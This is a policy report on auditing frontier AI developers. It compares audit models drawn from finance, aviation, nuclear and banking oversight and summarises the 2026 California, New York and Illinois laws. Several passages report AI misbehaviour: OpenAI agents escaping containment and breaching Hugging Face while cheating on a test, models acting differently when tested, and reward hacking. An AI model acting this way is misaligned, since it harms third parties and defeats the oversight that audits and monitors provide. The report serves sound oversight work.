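# Public audit of frontier AI: mandates, capability thresholds and disclosure

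## What auditing a frontier AI developer means

A frontier AI audit is an independent check of whether a frontier AI developer's statements and practices meet stated criteria, such as a law or the company's own safety policy. The auditor uses information that the public cannot see. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind make some of the best-known frontier models. The auditor may be a private firm licensed by a public authority, or a public audit body set up by law to inspect developers or oversee those who do.

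Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* (2026), an overview by a campaign group, makes the usual comparison between AI auditors and accounting firms, which sign off on a company's books so that investors can rely on them. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) surveyed outside testing as of December 2025 and concluded that auditing in the full sense did not yet exist. Most outside testers had the same access as an ordinary user. Illinois has since enacted a law that requires yearly independent audits, so what an auditor should look at is now a practical question.

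### From training data to release

Developers build a frontier model in stages, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists in order, though they overlap in practice. Staff first collect and clean a huge amount of text, images and other material, and they may filter out content they do not want the model to learn, such as dangerous knowledge. An outsider could begin checking at this stage. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) suggests that an auditor examine records of where the data came from and confirm that the filters removed known kinds of harmful content.

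Pretraining comes next. The developer runs the data through a neural network, a web of connections whose numerical strengths are called weights. When the network predicts wrongly, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly, and over billions or trillions of examples the network acquires broad knowledge. This takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The standard measure of the effort is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, written as a power of ten such as 10^26. Work on that scale leaves records, so an outsider could check the compute a company declares against its logs.

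Pretraining yields a base model, which developers then refine in post-training. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A program can often do the scoring in mathematics and coding, but if the model finds a way to fool the program, training reinforces that behaviour. An outsider could examine the tasks and scoring rules, and could use checkpoints, which are saved snapshots of the model, to see when an ability or a bad habit first appeared.

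Developers test the model throughout, alternating between post-training and tests until it meets their specification. Most leading companies also publish a safety framework, which describes the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. Outsiders can run their own tests at this stage. With more access, they could read the company's raw results, including unredacted reports from red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses.

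By then the company's own staff may already be using the model. Such internal deployment often precedes release, and some models are never released. A developer releases a model by opening it to customers, usually inside a product that adds filters and tools, or by publishing the weights for anyone to download. Outsiders can then test the product as any customer can, and an auditor could also examine usage logs, complaints and incident reports. But developers keep changing the product, and Brundage and colleagues warn that a sound finding can become misleading within days or weeks.

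*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) found that third parties have mostly tested models through external interfaces shortly before deployment, so they see little of how a company uses and protects a model internally.

The security incident that US lawmakers now cite happened during OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests in July 2026. OpenAI models got past controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research model whose agents were trying to cheat on a test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool had flagged suspicious activity on June 27, but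 on-call staff let the evaluation continue. OpenAI disclosed its part only on July 21, five days after Hugging Face had made the breach public.

In August, Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026) reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted the incident to shape a pending federal AI bill. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) reports that a Republican and a Democratic senator separately demanded information from OpenAI in September. Tests of OpenAI's public products would have revealed little of this, because OpenAI had never released the model that did most of the damage. Much of the public record comes from OpenAI itself. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at the company investigating the agents' behavior, but Charnock and colleagues note that the groups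 could not query the model involved.

### Evaluation, verification and audit

Suppose a company says that its newest model cannot help a novice make a pathogen. People use "evaluation", "verification" and "audit" almost interchangeably for checking such a claim. Brundage and colleagues distinguish the three terms, and the distinction is important to anyone who has to rely on the result.

An evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves. Testers might ask the model laboratory questions written by experts, or give novices a harmless stand-in task and compare those who have the model with those who have only a search engine. The result applies only to the model version, prompts and amount of effort used in the test. A well-run test in which novices gain real help is enough to refute a company's claim that its model gives them none, but a test that finds no help is weaker evidence, since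 better prompts or extra tools might change the result.

Testers also have difficulty showing that a model cannot do something. A model may refuse a question it is able to answer, so testing its underlying ability requires a version with minimal safeguards. While the weights stay private, testers depend on the company to provide that version. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release about the international report, some models can also tell a test from ordinary use and change their behaviour in response. A reassuring score may therefore reflect only how the model behaves when tested.

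Verification means checking whether a specific claim, commitment or figure is true. "Cannot help a novice" is too vague to verify, so a verifier would check the specific statements behind it. Suppose the company reports that it put two hundred questions to the model in May, that outside biologists graded the answers, and that the score fell below the company's own limit. The verifier would get the logs, regrade a sample, check that the model in the logs is the one on sale, and look for runs that the company left out. If everything matches, the company has told the truth about its test, but the test may still have been a poor one, because two hundred textbook questions, even if honestly graded, reveal little about practical help in a laboratory.

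An audit draws on both activities and goes beyond them. A qualified outsider systematically examines the company's records, technology and conduct, then gives an opinion on whether its claims are accurate, whether it meets the relevant standards, or both. For the pathogen claim, the auditor first needs a criterion for how much help counts and to what sort of novice, which a law or the company's safety framework may supply. The auditor then judges whether the company's test could have detected that much help and, if not, has further tests run.

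The auditor would then want to know three things that no test of the model can settle: whether the people who approved the release had seen the results, whether a thief could copy the weights and remove the model's refusals, and whether a later change to the model would prompt a new test. A company can be truthful about its testing and still fail on these points. The auditor's final opinion should carry an assurance level, a grade showing how much of the opinion rests on verified evidence and how much on trust in the developer.

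System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, may mention that an outside group tested the model. Such testing is an evaluation and does not mean that anyone has audited the company.

### Scale, capability and safeguards

Auditors can examine the scale of a developer's work, the capability of its models, or its safeguards and general conduct. Scale means computing power, above all the compute used to train each model. Checking it is largely verification, because a true figure exists somewhere in the company's records. Assessing capability requires evaluation. Auditing safeguards and conduct requires the widest range of evidence. Brundage and colleagues list monitoring dashboards, board minutes, internal decision logs and interviews with staff, among many other sources.

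Training compute is a less reliable proxy for a model's capability than it once seemed. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power at the time of use. The training figure excludes the computing power used to answer customers' requests. Distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", weakens the link further. Some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models with as few as 1,000 such examples. A low training compute figure is therefore weak evidence that a model is harmless, although distillation alone cannot advance the frontier because it needs a stronger model to copy.

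A model's capability is a poor guide to how well its developer controls it. OpenAI describes the research model behind the Hugging Face breach as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, so an auditor who looked only at compute would have had no obvious reason to single it out. An evaluator testing its hacking skills, as OpenAI was doing, would have found it formidable. The failure was in the safeguards, because OpenAI ran the models with reduced protections and on infrastructure that let separate agents reach one another and the internet.

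Training compute is still useful to a regulator because a company can estimate it before a training run begins, when there is no model to test. This is partly why audit rules tend to contain two kinds of threshold. A coverage threshold, such as an amount of training compute or revenue, determines which developers or models the rules apply to. A capability threshold is a defined level of model ability that triggers a duty when a model reaches it.

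A coverage threshold has to be usable before an audit begins. The company must be able to tell from its own records whether the law applies, and the agency must be able to form a view without access it does not yet have. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI by capability, as anything within a year of the best systems, but they accept that proxies like compute, revenue and spending are easier to administer and more predictable for companies. Because these proxies are imperfect, some harmless developers will bear the cost of an audit and some dangerous ones may escape it.

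Capability thresholds determine what developers already covered by the rules must do. A rule might require a developer to add safeguards before release once its model gives novices more than a set amount of help with pathogens. A compute threshold cannot serve this purpose, because two models trained with the same compute may differ greatly in biological ability if one developer filtered the relevant papers out of the training data. Capability thresholds would be poorly suited to deciding which developers to cover, because someone would have to examine a model to learn whether the rules applied, and a company outside the rules has no duty to allow that.

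### The argument over a public role

The case for a public role starts from developers' control of the evidence. Outsiders know especially little about the models that companies use internally, and Brundage and colleagues describe a system in which developers take part voluntarily, negotiate the terms, and can influence the timing, scope and publication of what outsiders find. An assessor who hopes to see the next model has a reason to soften criticism of the current one. Others can also be harmed when something goes wrong, as Hugging Face was. A public body with legal powers could demand records and take the choice of assessor away from the company. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, favours letting companies, which hold much of the expertise, design their own safety practices while public bodies check the companies'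 claims about those practices.

The case against government auditors is that they may lack the skill, move too slowly and leak secrets. Brundage and colleagues argue that most governments struggle to recruit and keep the necessary experts, and that a public monopoly on auditing would also concentrate power and make politically motivated investigations more likely. Each additional person who sees model weights or training methods could leak them, a risk that Charnock and colleagues would reduce by supervising assessors and limiting what they may take off site. The objection about skill is not decisive, because the UK AI Security Institute reports more than 100 technical staff, and both it and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have found problems that developers fixed before release. CAISI has far fewer resources, though. Brundage and colleagues prefer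 private auditors under public supervision, but some of them have a stake in that conclusion because they work for organisations that assess AI companies. Financial auditing already works this way, with private firms examining the books and a public authority setting the rules and punishing bad audits.

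## How established audit bodies work and where they have failed

In US financial auditing, that public authority is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). A legislator designing an AI audit regime could copy it or look to state audit offices, aircraft certification, nuclear inspection or bank supervision. All of these have long records, and investigators have examined at least one failure of each in detail.

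### Private auditors under a public overseer

The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding large debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts while also earning consulting fees from Enron. American accountants had largely regulated themselves until the US Congress responded with the *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*. The Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to register, inspect and discipline the firms that audit listed companies, but companies still choose and pay their own auditors.

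The PCAOB is a nonprofit corporation outside the government, and the act lets it pay salaries comparable to those in the private sector. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, appoints the PCAOB's five full-time members and approves its rules and budget. Exactly two of the five must be current or former certified public accountants. A compulsory fee on listed companies and brokers provides most of the PCAOB's money, and the U.S. Code does not count that fee as public money. The 2026 budget is $362.1 million, 9.4% less than the year before (Ho, 2026, *SEC Approves PCAOB’s 2026 Budget With Major Cuts to Spending*). Fines pay for accounting scholarships, so the board cannot raise its income by punishing more firms.

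The board's power over audit firms comes mainly from registration. An unregistered firm may not audit a listed company, and a firm that wants to register must agree in advance to supply testimony and documents. The board can demand a firm's work papers, which record what the auditor checked and must support its conclusions. Firms must keep these papers for at least seven years. The board has less power over the audited company. It can request documents, but if the company refuses, the board has to ask the SEC for a subpoena. An AI overseer with the same powers could read an auditor's work papers but might struggle to see the developer's logs.

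The U.S. Code requires yearly inspections of firms with more than 100 listed clients, and inspections at least every three years for the rest. Inspectors choose which audits to review mostly by risk. They look for "Part I.A" deficiencies, meaning the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion. Such a deficiency does not necessarily mean the company's accounts are wrong, as the PCAOB (2026) notes in its report on Deloitte. The board publishes its inspection reports but withholds criticism of a firm's quality controls if the firm fixes the problem within 12 months.

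The latest reports on the largest firms came out in August 2026 and cover inspections in 2025. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives a combined deficiency rate of 8% for Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, down from 20% in 2024 and 26% in 2023. EY's rate fell from 37% to 5% in two years. The next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, had rates of 34% and 33%. Across firms of all sizes, the rate was 39% in 2024 (Thomson Reuters, 2025). *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that inspectors faulted 66% of the brokerage audits they examined in 2025.

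The Big Four's improvement may not be entirely real. *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, calculates that the earlier trend would have produced a rate of 14% to 17% in 2025, and puts the odds of so large a fall happening by chance at 1 in 14,000. It suggests that the board, or the SEC, which oversees it, may have removed findings that inspectors had proposed. The board dated the four reports over nine weeks, whereas all four had carried the same date a year earlier. The post concedes that its explanation is speculative. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff, and a change in how inspectors chose audits could also have affected the rate. Outsiders cannot determine the cause because the law keeps draft reports confidential. Anyone reading an AI overseer's statistics would face the same difficulty,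 since a fall in recorded faults could mean better audits or a more lenient overseer.

Enforcement has also weakened. The board brought 37 disciplinary actions in 2025 and its penalties fell by half, to about $17.6 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026). The act allows the board to suspend or expel firms and individuals, and to fine a firm up to $2 million per violation, or $15 million for intentional, reckless or repeatedly negligent conduct, before adjustment for inflation.

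The clearest failure involved BF Borgers, a small audit firm with many clients. In May 2024 the SEC charged it with fraud in audits and reviews behind more than 1,500 company filings (SEC, 2024). Staff had copied old work papers, changed the dates and recorded planning meetings that never took place. Daily Maverick (2024) reports that the firm had done badly in its last two annual inspections and that the PCAOB had cited a 100% deficiency rate. The firm still kept signing audits until the SEC shut it down.

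Senior staff at KPMG, a large audit firm, got around inspection by obtaining stolen lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to examine and revising work papers for some of them after the audits were complete. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty for this and for cheating on internal training exams, according to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019). An AI developer that learned an evaluator's questions in advance could similarly revise the evidence before the evaluator examined it.

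The PCAOB came close to abolition in 2025. House Republicans passed a plan to fold it into the SEC, but the Senate parliamentarian ruled that the provision would need 60 votes (Flook, 2025, *PCAOB Elimination Plan Flies Into ‘Byrd Rule’ Wall in Senate*), and the Senate dropped it. The SEC then replaced all but one of the board's members, which it could do easily because in 2010 the Supreme Court had struck down the clause that let it remove members only for good cause. The PCAOB was still operating in November 2026, when it set up five new enforcement units (Bramwell, 2026, *PCAOB Creates Five Units Within Enforcement Division*).

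An accountant is also challenging the board's funding, appointments and disciplinary system in court. In June 2026 an appeals court ruled that the accountant could not sue anonymously but did not decide the constitutional questions, according to King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin* (2026). The Trump administration has sided with the board in litigation over its powers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump DOJ Defends Audit Board That Survived GOP Elimination Bid* (2025).

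### State audit offices

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) and the UK National Audit Office examine government spending and performance on behalf of the legislature. They use their own staff and the legislature funds them, so the departments they audit do not control their fees. Both publish most of their reports.

Long, fixed terms protect the heads of audit offices. The US comptroller general, who heads the GAO, serves a single 15-year term, and only Congress can remove them, by impeachment or a joint resolution. The head of the UK office serves a single ten-year term. The prime minister can nominate someone only with the agreement of the chair of the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, who by custom belongs to the opposition.

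British law gives the National Audit Office access to the documents it reasonably needs, though it may not question the merits of government policy. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) has broad rights to federal records and can sue an agency that withholds them. In 2002, however, a federal judge dismissed its suit for records of Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force, and the GAO did not appeal.

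Neither office can order anyone to act on its findings, and banking shows the harm this can do. US law makes regulators take increasingly severe steps as a bank's capital, the cushion that absorbs its losses, falls. The GAO and others have warned since the 1990s that capital is a late signal, because a bank's health can deteriorate well before its capital does. In 2011 the GAO recommended that regulators consider triggers based on other signs of trouble. Regulators considered the idea but did not adopt it, the ABA Banking Journal (2023) reported after Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed in March 2023.

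The GAO tried again in March 2024, when it advised the Federal Reserve to give its examiners clearer, measurable criteria for escalating a problem. The Fed agreed, but had not made the change when the GAO returned to the subject that November. The GAO also asked Congress to consider requiring the earlier triggers by law. A state audit office depends on others to act on its advice, which can take more than a decade even when the advice is right.

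An audit body's independence also depends on how its head is appointed, and in late 2026 the American procedure broke down. By law, a bipartisan panel recommends at least three candidates to the president for comptroller general, the head of the GAO (Krawzak, 2026, *Bipartisan process for picking GAO chief breaks down*). The previous search had taken more than a year. This time members of Congress had 24 hours to find candidates, according to Heckman (2026), in *Lame-duck Congress expedites search for next GAO leader*, and leading Democrats called the process a "sham". Days later President Trump picked Eric Ueland, a deputy at the White House budget office, whose appointment requires Senate confirmation. The GAO had challenged the administration's spending and workforce decisions (Heckman, 2026, *Trump taps OMB deputy to lead GAO amid rushed selection process*). The 15-year term that shields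 a good auditor from political pressure would also keep a partisan one in office.

### Manufacturers' staff who certify for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to approve every new airliner design, but it has never had enough engineers to check each part itself. The law lets it delegate, and under the present system a manufacturer sets up a unit of its own employees, paid by the company, to review designs and test results on the FAA's behalf. At the time of the Boeing 737 MAX, Boeing's unit had roughly 1,500 people, and the FAA office that supervised it had a few dozen.

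The FAA can inspect a manufacturer's records, refuse a certificate, fine the company, withdraw the delegation or ground a fleet. In practice it relies heavily on what the company chooses to disclose. It publishes certificates and safety directives, but most of the engineering analysis behind them stays confidential.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. Boeing had made MCAS considerably more powerful during development. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, reported in October 2019 that the FAA had received only fragmented information about MCAS and had not understood the system well enough to judge it.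 The panel also saw signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees acting for the FAA.

The House Transportation Committee's final report, in September 2020, was harsher. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the outcome catastrophic. Some Boeing employees with FAA duties knew of this, but the committee found no evidence that anyone had told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents with such duties reported undue pressure. The committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts after Boeing objected.

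An expert committee appointed by the US transportation secretary still defended delegation in January 2020, concluding that the system was effective and had contributed to an exceptional safety record. Commercial flying had become much safer during decades of delegation. Congress kept delegation but tightened the rules in December 2020. The FAA must now approve each company employee who acts on its behalf, and companies may not interfere with those employees' work. The FAA must also examine the assumptions about how pilots will react that lie behind the design of a critical new aircraft system before it delegates the remaining checks.

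### Inspectors who work at the plant

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations at least two of its own inspectors at each operating nuclear power plant. These resident inspectors walk the site, attend meetings, watch tests and read maintenance records. Specialists from regional offices join them for particular inspections. Accounting for nuclear material is a separate task with its own rules.

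Under the regulations in force in 2025, a US nuclear plant had to give the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors an office and the same immediate access as its regular employees. Staff could not warn colleagues that an inspector was coming. The commission normally moves resident inspectors after seven years at most, so that they do not grow too close to the people they oversee. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the commission to rewrite its regulations within 18 months, so some of these details may change.

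The industry pays most of the cost through fees, but a plant cannot choose its inspectors or negotiate their pay. The NRC publishes inspection reports, except on sensitive security matters, and grades significant findings by colour from green to red. It can issue fines, order repairs, or suspend or revoke an operating licence.

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole through more than six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin inner lining of stainless steel still held back the high-pressure coolant. Nobody was hurt, but the plant had come close to a serious accident.

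The GAO reported in 2004 that NRC inspectors had seen signs of trouble, including acid deposits and clogged air filters, but had not recognised how important they were or fully passed them on. NRC headquarters made a separate mistake when it agreed to let the plant run until February 2002, after its staff had drafted an order to shut it for inspection by the end of 2001. The NRC's own inspector general found that a wish to limit the owner's financial losses had strongly influenced that decision. The NRC fined the owner $5.45 million in 2005.

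Embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside an AI developer with nearly the same access as an employee, would be in a similar position. Davis-Besse shows that inspectors can work on site, have the right documents and still miss the problem.

### Continuous examination of banks

The Federal Reserve assigns a team of examiners to each large bank it supervises. They monitor the bank throughout the year and examine specific areas, such as lending or computer security, in more depth. The examiners are public employees with a legal right to the bank's records. The Fed pays for them from its own income and charges the largest banking groups for supervision.

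A Fed examiner who finds a weakness usually begins with a confidential written demand that the bank fix it. If that fails, the Fed can bring an enforcement action, which may limit the bank's growth, impose fines or remove executives. The Fed publishes formal enforcement orders and the results of its yearly stress tests. It keeps ratings and ordinary examination findings secret, so depositors cannot see when a bank has a long list of unresolved problems.

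Silicon Valley Bank roughly tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On March 9, 2023, customers withdrew more than $40 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next morning. The Federal Reserve's own review, which its vice chair for supervision, Michael Barr, published seven weeks later, reported that the bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times the average for similar banks.

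Examiners had therefore found much of what was wrong, though the review also faulted them for underestimating how serious it was. Their main failing was acting too slowly. The GAO traced supervisory concerns about the bank to 2018 and found that the Fed had not completed any enforcement action to make the bank address them. The regional Reserve Bank downgraded Silicon Valley Bank in June 2022 and started work on an enforcement action in August, but had not finished it seven months later, according to Reg Report's *Regulators, with prior knowledge of issues at failed banks, missed early opportunities* (2023).

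Staff told the Fed's reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before reaching a conclusion. Barr partly blamed a shift in supervisory policy in the preceding years. Michelle Bowman, another Fed governor, objected that one board member had conducted the review and called for an independent one. The GAO's separate investigation supports the finding about delay, whatever its cause.

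Signature Bank, which failed the same weekend, had a different supervisor, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. That agency blamed a shortage of examiners in New York, where it had postponed or never completed some reviews of the bank, according to JD Supra.

| Form and example | Who audits | Who pays | Legal access | What the public sees | Sanctions | Documented failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
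| Private auditors under a public overseer: PCAOB | Private firms, which the PCAOB inspects | Companies pay auditors; a compulsory fee funds the PCAOB | Auditors' work papers; SEC subpoena for the client's records | Inspection reports, minus quality-control faults fixed within a year | Fines, suspension, loss of registration | BF Borgers kept auditing after a 100% deficiency rate |
| State audit office: GAO, National Audit Office | Public employees | The legislature | Government records | Most reports | None; reports to the legislature | Bank regulators did not adopt the GAO's 2011 advice |
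| Delegated certification: FAA | Manufacturer's employees under FAA supervision | The manufacturer | Manufacturer's records, though the FAA relies on what it is shown | Certificates and safety directives | Fines, refusal of certificates, grounding | 737 MAX: the FAA did not understand MCAS |
| Resident inspectors: NRC | Public employees at the plant | Mostly industry fees | Same as regular plant employees | Inspection reports and colour grades | Fines, orders, loss of licence | Davis-Besse: inspectors missed the meaning of visible signs |
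| Continuous examination: Federal Reserve | Public employees assigned to the bank | The Fed, with charges on large banks | Bank records and staff | Enforcement orders and stress-test results | Fines, limits on growth, removal of executives | Silicon Valley Bank: no enforcement action before it failed |

### What an AI audit body could copy

The PCAOB can compare audit firms because accounting has settled, published standards for how companies prepare their accounts and how much evidence auditors need. AI has few such standards, so two competent auditors could disagree about what experiment would show that a model gives a novice no real help with a pathogen, and an overseer would have no agreed basis for faulting either. A deficiency rate for AI auditors would mean little until AI has agreed standards.

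Much of what the PCAOB checks is simpler than resolving a scientific dispute. An inspector could, for example, catch an AI auditor who copied last year's work papers or invented a meeting. Rules on keeping records, a second reviewer for each audit, and the power to expel bad auditors would all transfer to AI auditing. So would the freedom to pay competitive salaries, which would make recruitment easier.

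Brundage and colleagues recommend a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modeled on the PCAOB. It would need government approval for its standards and could revoke an auditor's accreditation. US law may also require government supervision, because the federal government cannot give a private body governmental authority without supervising it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026).

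The PCAOB's recent history suggests that its formal independence is easier to copy than independence in practice. The SEC replaced most of the PCAOB's board despite its nonprofit status. Under the PCAOB system, auditors also still depend financially on the companies they audit. This matters because, in a field experiment in India, auditors reported more truthfully after a change in who chose and paid them.

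Resident inspection works best when the inspected site changes slowly. Most American reactors are decades old, so an inspector has years to learn how a plant should look and sound. An AI developer may replace its leading model within months, and its internal tools change even faster. An inspector there would need continual training and help from specialists, and seven years might be too long to spend away from research. Access is the part worth copying, because an inspector with an employee's view of internal systems could have learned of the June 27 warning at OpenAI while the test was still running. Placing inspectors at every frontier developer would also be much cheaper than covering every nuclear plant, because there are so few developers.

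The FAA approved the 737 MAX as a variant of a design it had first certified in 1967, and Boeing gave MCAS, the plane's automated flight-control software, much of its power late in development. AI products also change often, so an audit rule has to specify which changes reopen the audit, and someone outside the company needs enough information to notice those changes. Regulators probably have to delegate some of the work to developers, who employ so many of the experts and run most of the tests. The 737 MAX is a strong reason not to delegate the review of novel and dangerous features, and to give employees who do delegated work a protected way to report directly to the regulator.

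Bank examiners can use decades of data on loans and bank failures to estimate how often a given weakness leads to losses, and capital rules draw on that record. AI auditors have no comparable record, because AI has had few serious accidents and none of the catastrophes that AI rules aim to prevent. An auditor who wants to stop a release will often have to argue from test results and plausible reasoning. Fed examiners had far better data and stronger legal powers, but they still hesitated for months because they felt they needed more proof.

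The GAO's proposed bank triggers are meant to counter that hesitation by forcing regulators to act on early signs of danger, before losses occur. Capability thresholds have the same purpose in AI. They are harder to set without a record of past losses, but leaving every decision to an examiner's judgment would recreate the conditions in which Silicon Valley Bank failed.

A state audit office would be better suited to auditing the AI regulator than to inspecting developers directly, because its rights of access mainly cover government records and it cannot order developers to fix problems. Much of what the public knows about the failures at Davis-Besse and Silicon Valley Bank comes from the GAO, which supervised neither and could ask why the responsible agencies had waited to act.

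## What the law already requires in late 2026

Bank examiners and nuclear inspectors have a legal right to see the records they ask for. Comparable laws for AI are new and mostly weaker. California has required reports from frontier developers since January 1, 2026, and New York and Illinois will do so from January 1, 2027. Only Illinois will require the largest developers to hire an independent auditor, starting in 2028. The US federal government tests models only when developers agree. The European Union and South Korea have given officials powers to investigate, though the EU's began only in August 2026.

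### California: reports without inspection

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on September 29, 2025. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) gives the act's effective date as January 1, 2026. The act covers developers that train a model using more than a set amount of computing power. Its heavier duties fall on large developers, whose yearly revenue also exceeds a set figure. New York and Illinois use the same computing power and revenue tests.

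All three laws address "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades human control.

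*California SB 53* (2025), reproduced in full by AGORA, requires a large developer to publish a safety framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. By the time the developer releases a new or substantially changed model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The framework must describe the developer's approach to using outside evaluators, but the law sets no minimum amount of outside testing.

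Developers send other reports confidentially to the state's Office of Emergency Services. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Large developers must also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer specifies.

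The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Unauthorised access to a model's weights and loss of control of a model count only if they lead to death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised also counts. The only other incident that counts is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

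Incidents like the Hugging Face breach could fall outside the reporting requirement. The breach caused no reported injuries, so a duty to report it would probably depend on the deception category. Lawyers could argue either way about whether the agents deceived OpenAI or merely evaded its controls. Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California still needs to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

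Members of the public can also report incidents (California Governor's Office, 2025). The Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review the public's. From January 1, 2027, it must also give the legislature and governor an anonymised, aggregated report on incidents each year.

SB 53 gives the office no power to enter a developer's premises, demand its logs or test its models. The attorney general can sue over a missing report, a misleading statement or a developer's failure to follow its own framework, but first needs some reason to suspect a violation, which may have to come from an employee. If staff who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents tell the attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger, the developer may not punish them for it. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel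 for such warnings and give the person who raised one a monthly update. Employees in other roles would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

### New York: a shorter deadline and a regulator that can write rules

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 and the final version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley. The New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026) contains the final text, much of which matches California's law almost word for word, including the rules on frameworks and release reports.

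New York's deadline for reporting incidents is stricter than California's. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that it happened, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that it did. Suppose a monitoring tool shows on a Monday that a model has deceived its developer in a dangerous way, and engineers take ten days to confirm it. In New York, the report could be due on the Thursday after the tool's finding. In California, the company could argue that it discovered the incident only when engineers confirmed it, and then take another 15 days to report it.

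The reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. Large developers must send it summaries of internal-use assessments every three months. A developer can request a different schedule, but in New York the office must approve it. Every two years, large developers must also file a statement giving their names, addresses and, if they are privately held, main owners.

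New York's new office has broader power to write regulations than California's, which can do so only to recognise equivalent federal rules. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* explains that New York's regulations could add reporting or publication duties, including about what happened after an incident. The office could therefore require more detail without new legislation, though the developer would still supply it. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) confirms that neither New York nor California requires an independent audit.

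### Illinois: yearly audits from 2028

Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the Illinois law, SB 315, on July 6, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Cooley gives the effective date as January 1, 2028, which is when the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor begin. The official text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires large developers to file a yearly disclosure statement from January 1, 2027. The Act sets no later start date for incident reports and internal-use summaries, so those duties appear to begin then too.

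Developers must report incidents to both the state attorney general and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. As in the other two states, an imminent threat to life shortens the deadline to 24 hours.

A large developer must retain an independent auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience working with experts in frontier AI safety, but no state agency has to approve the auditor.

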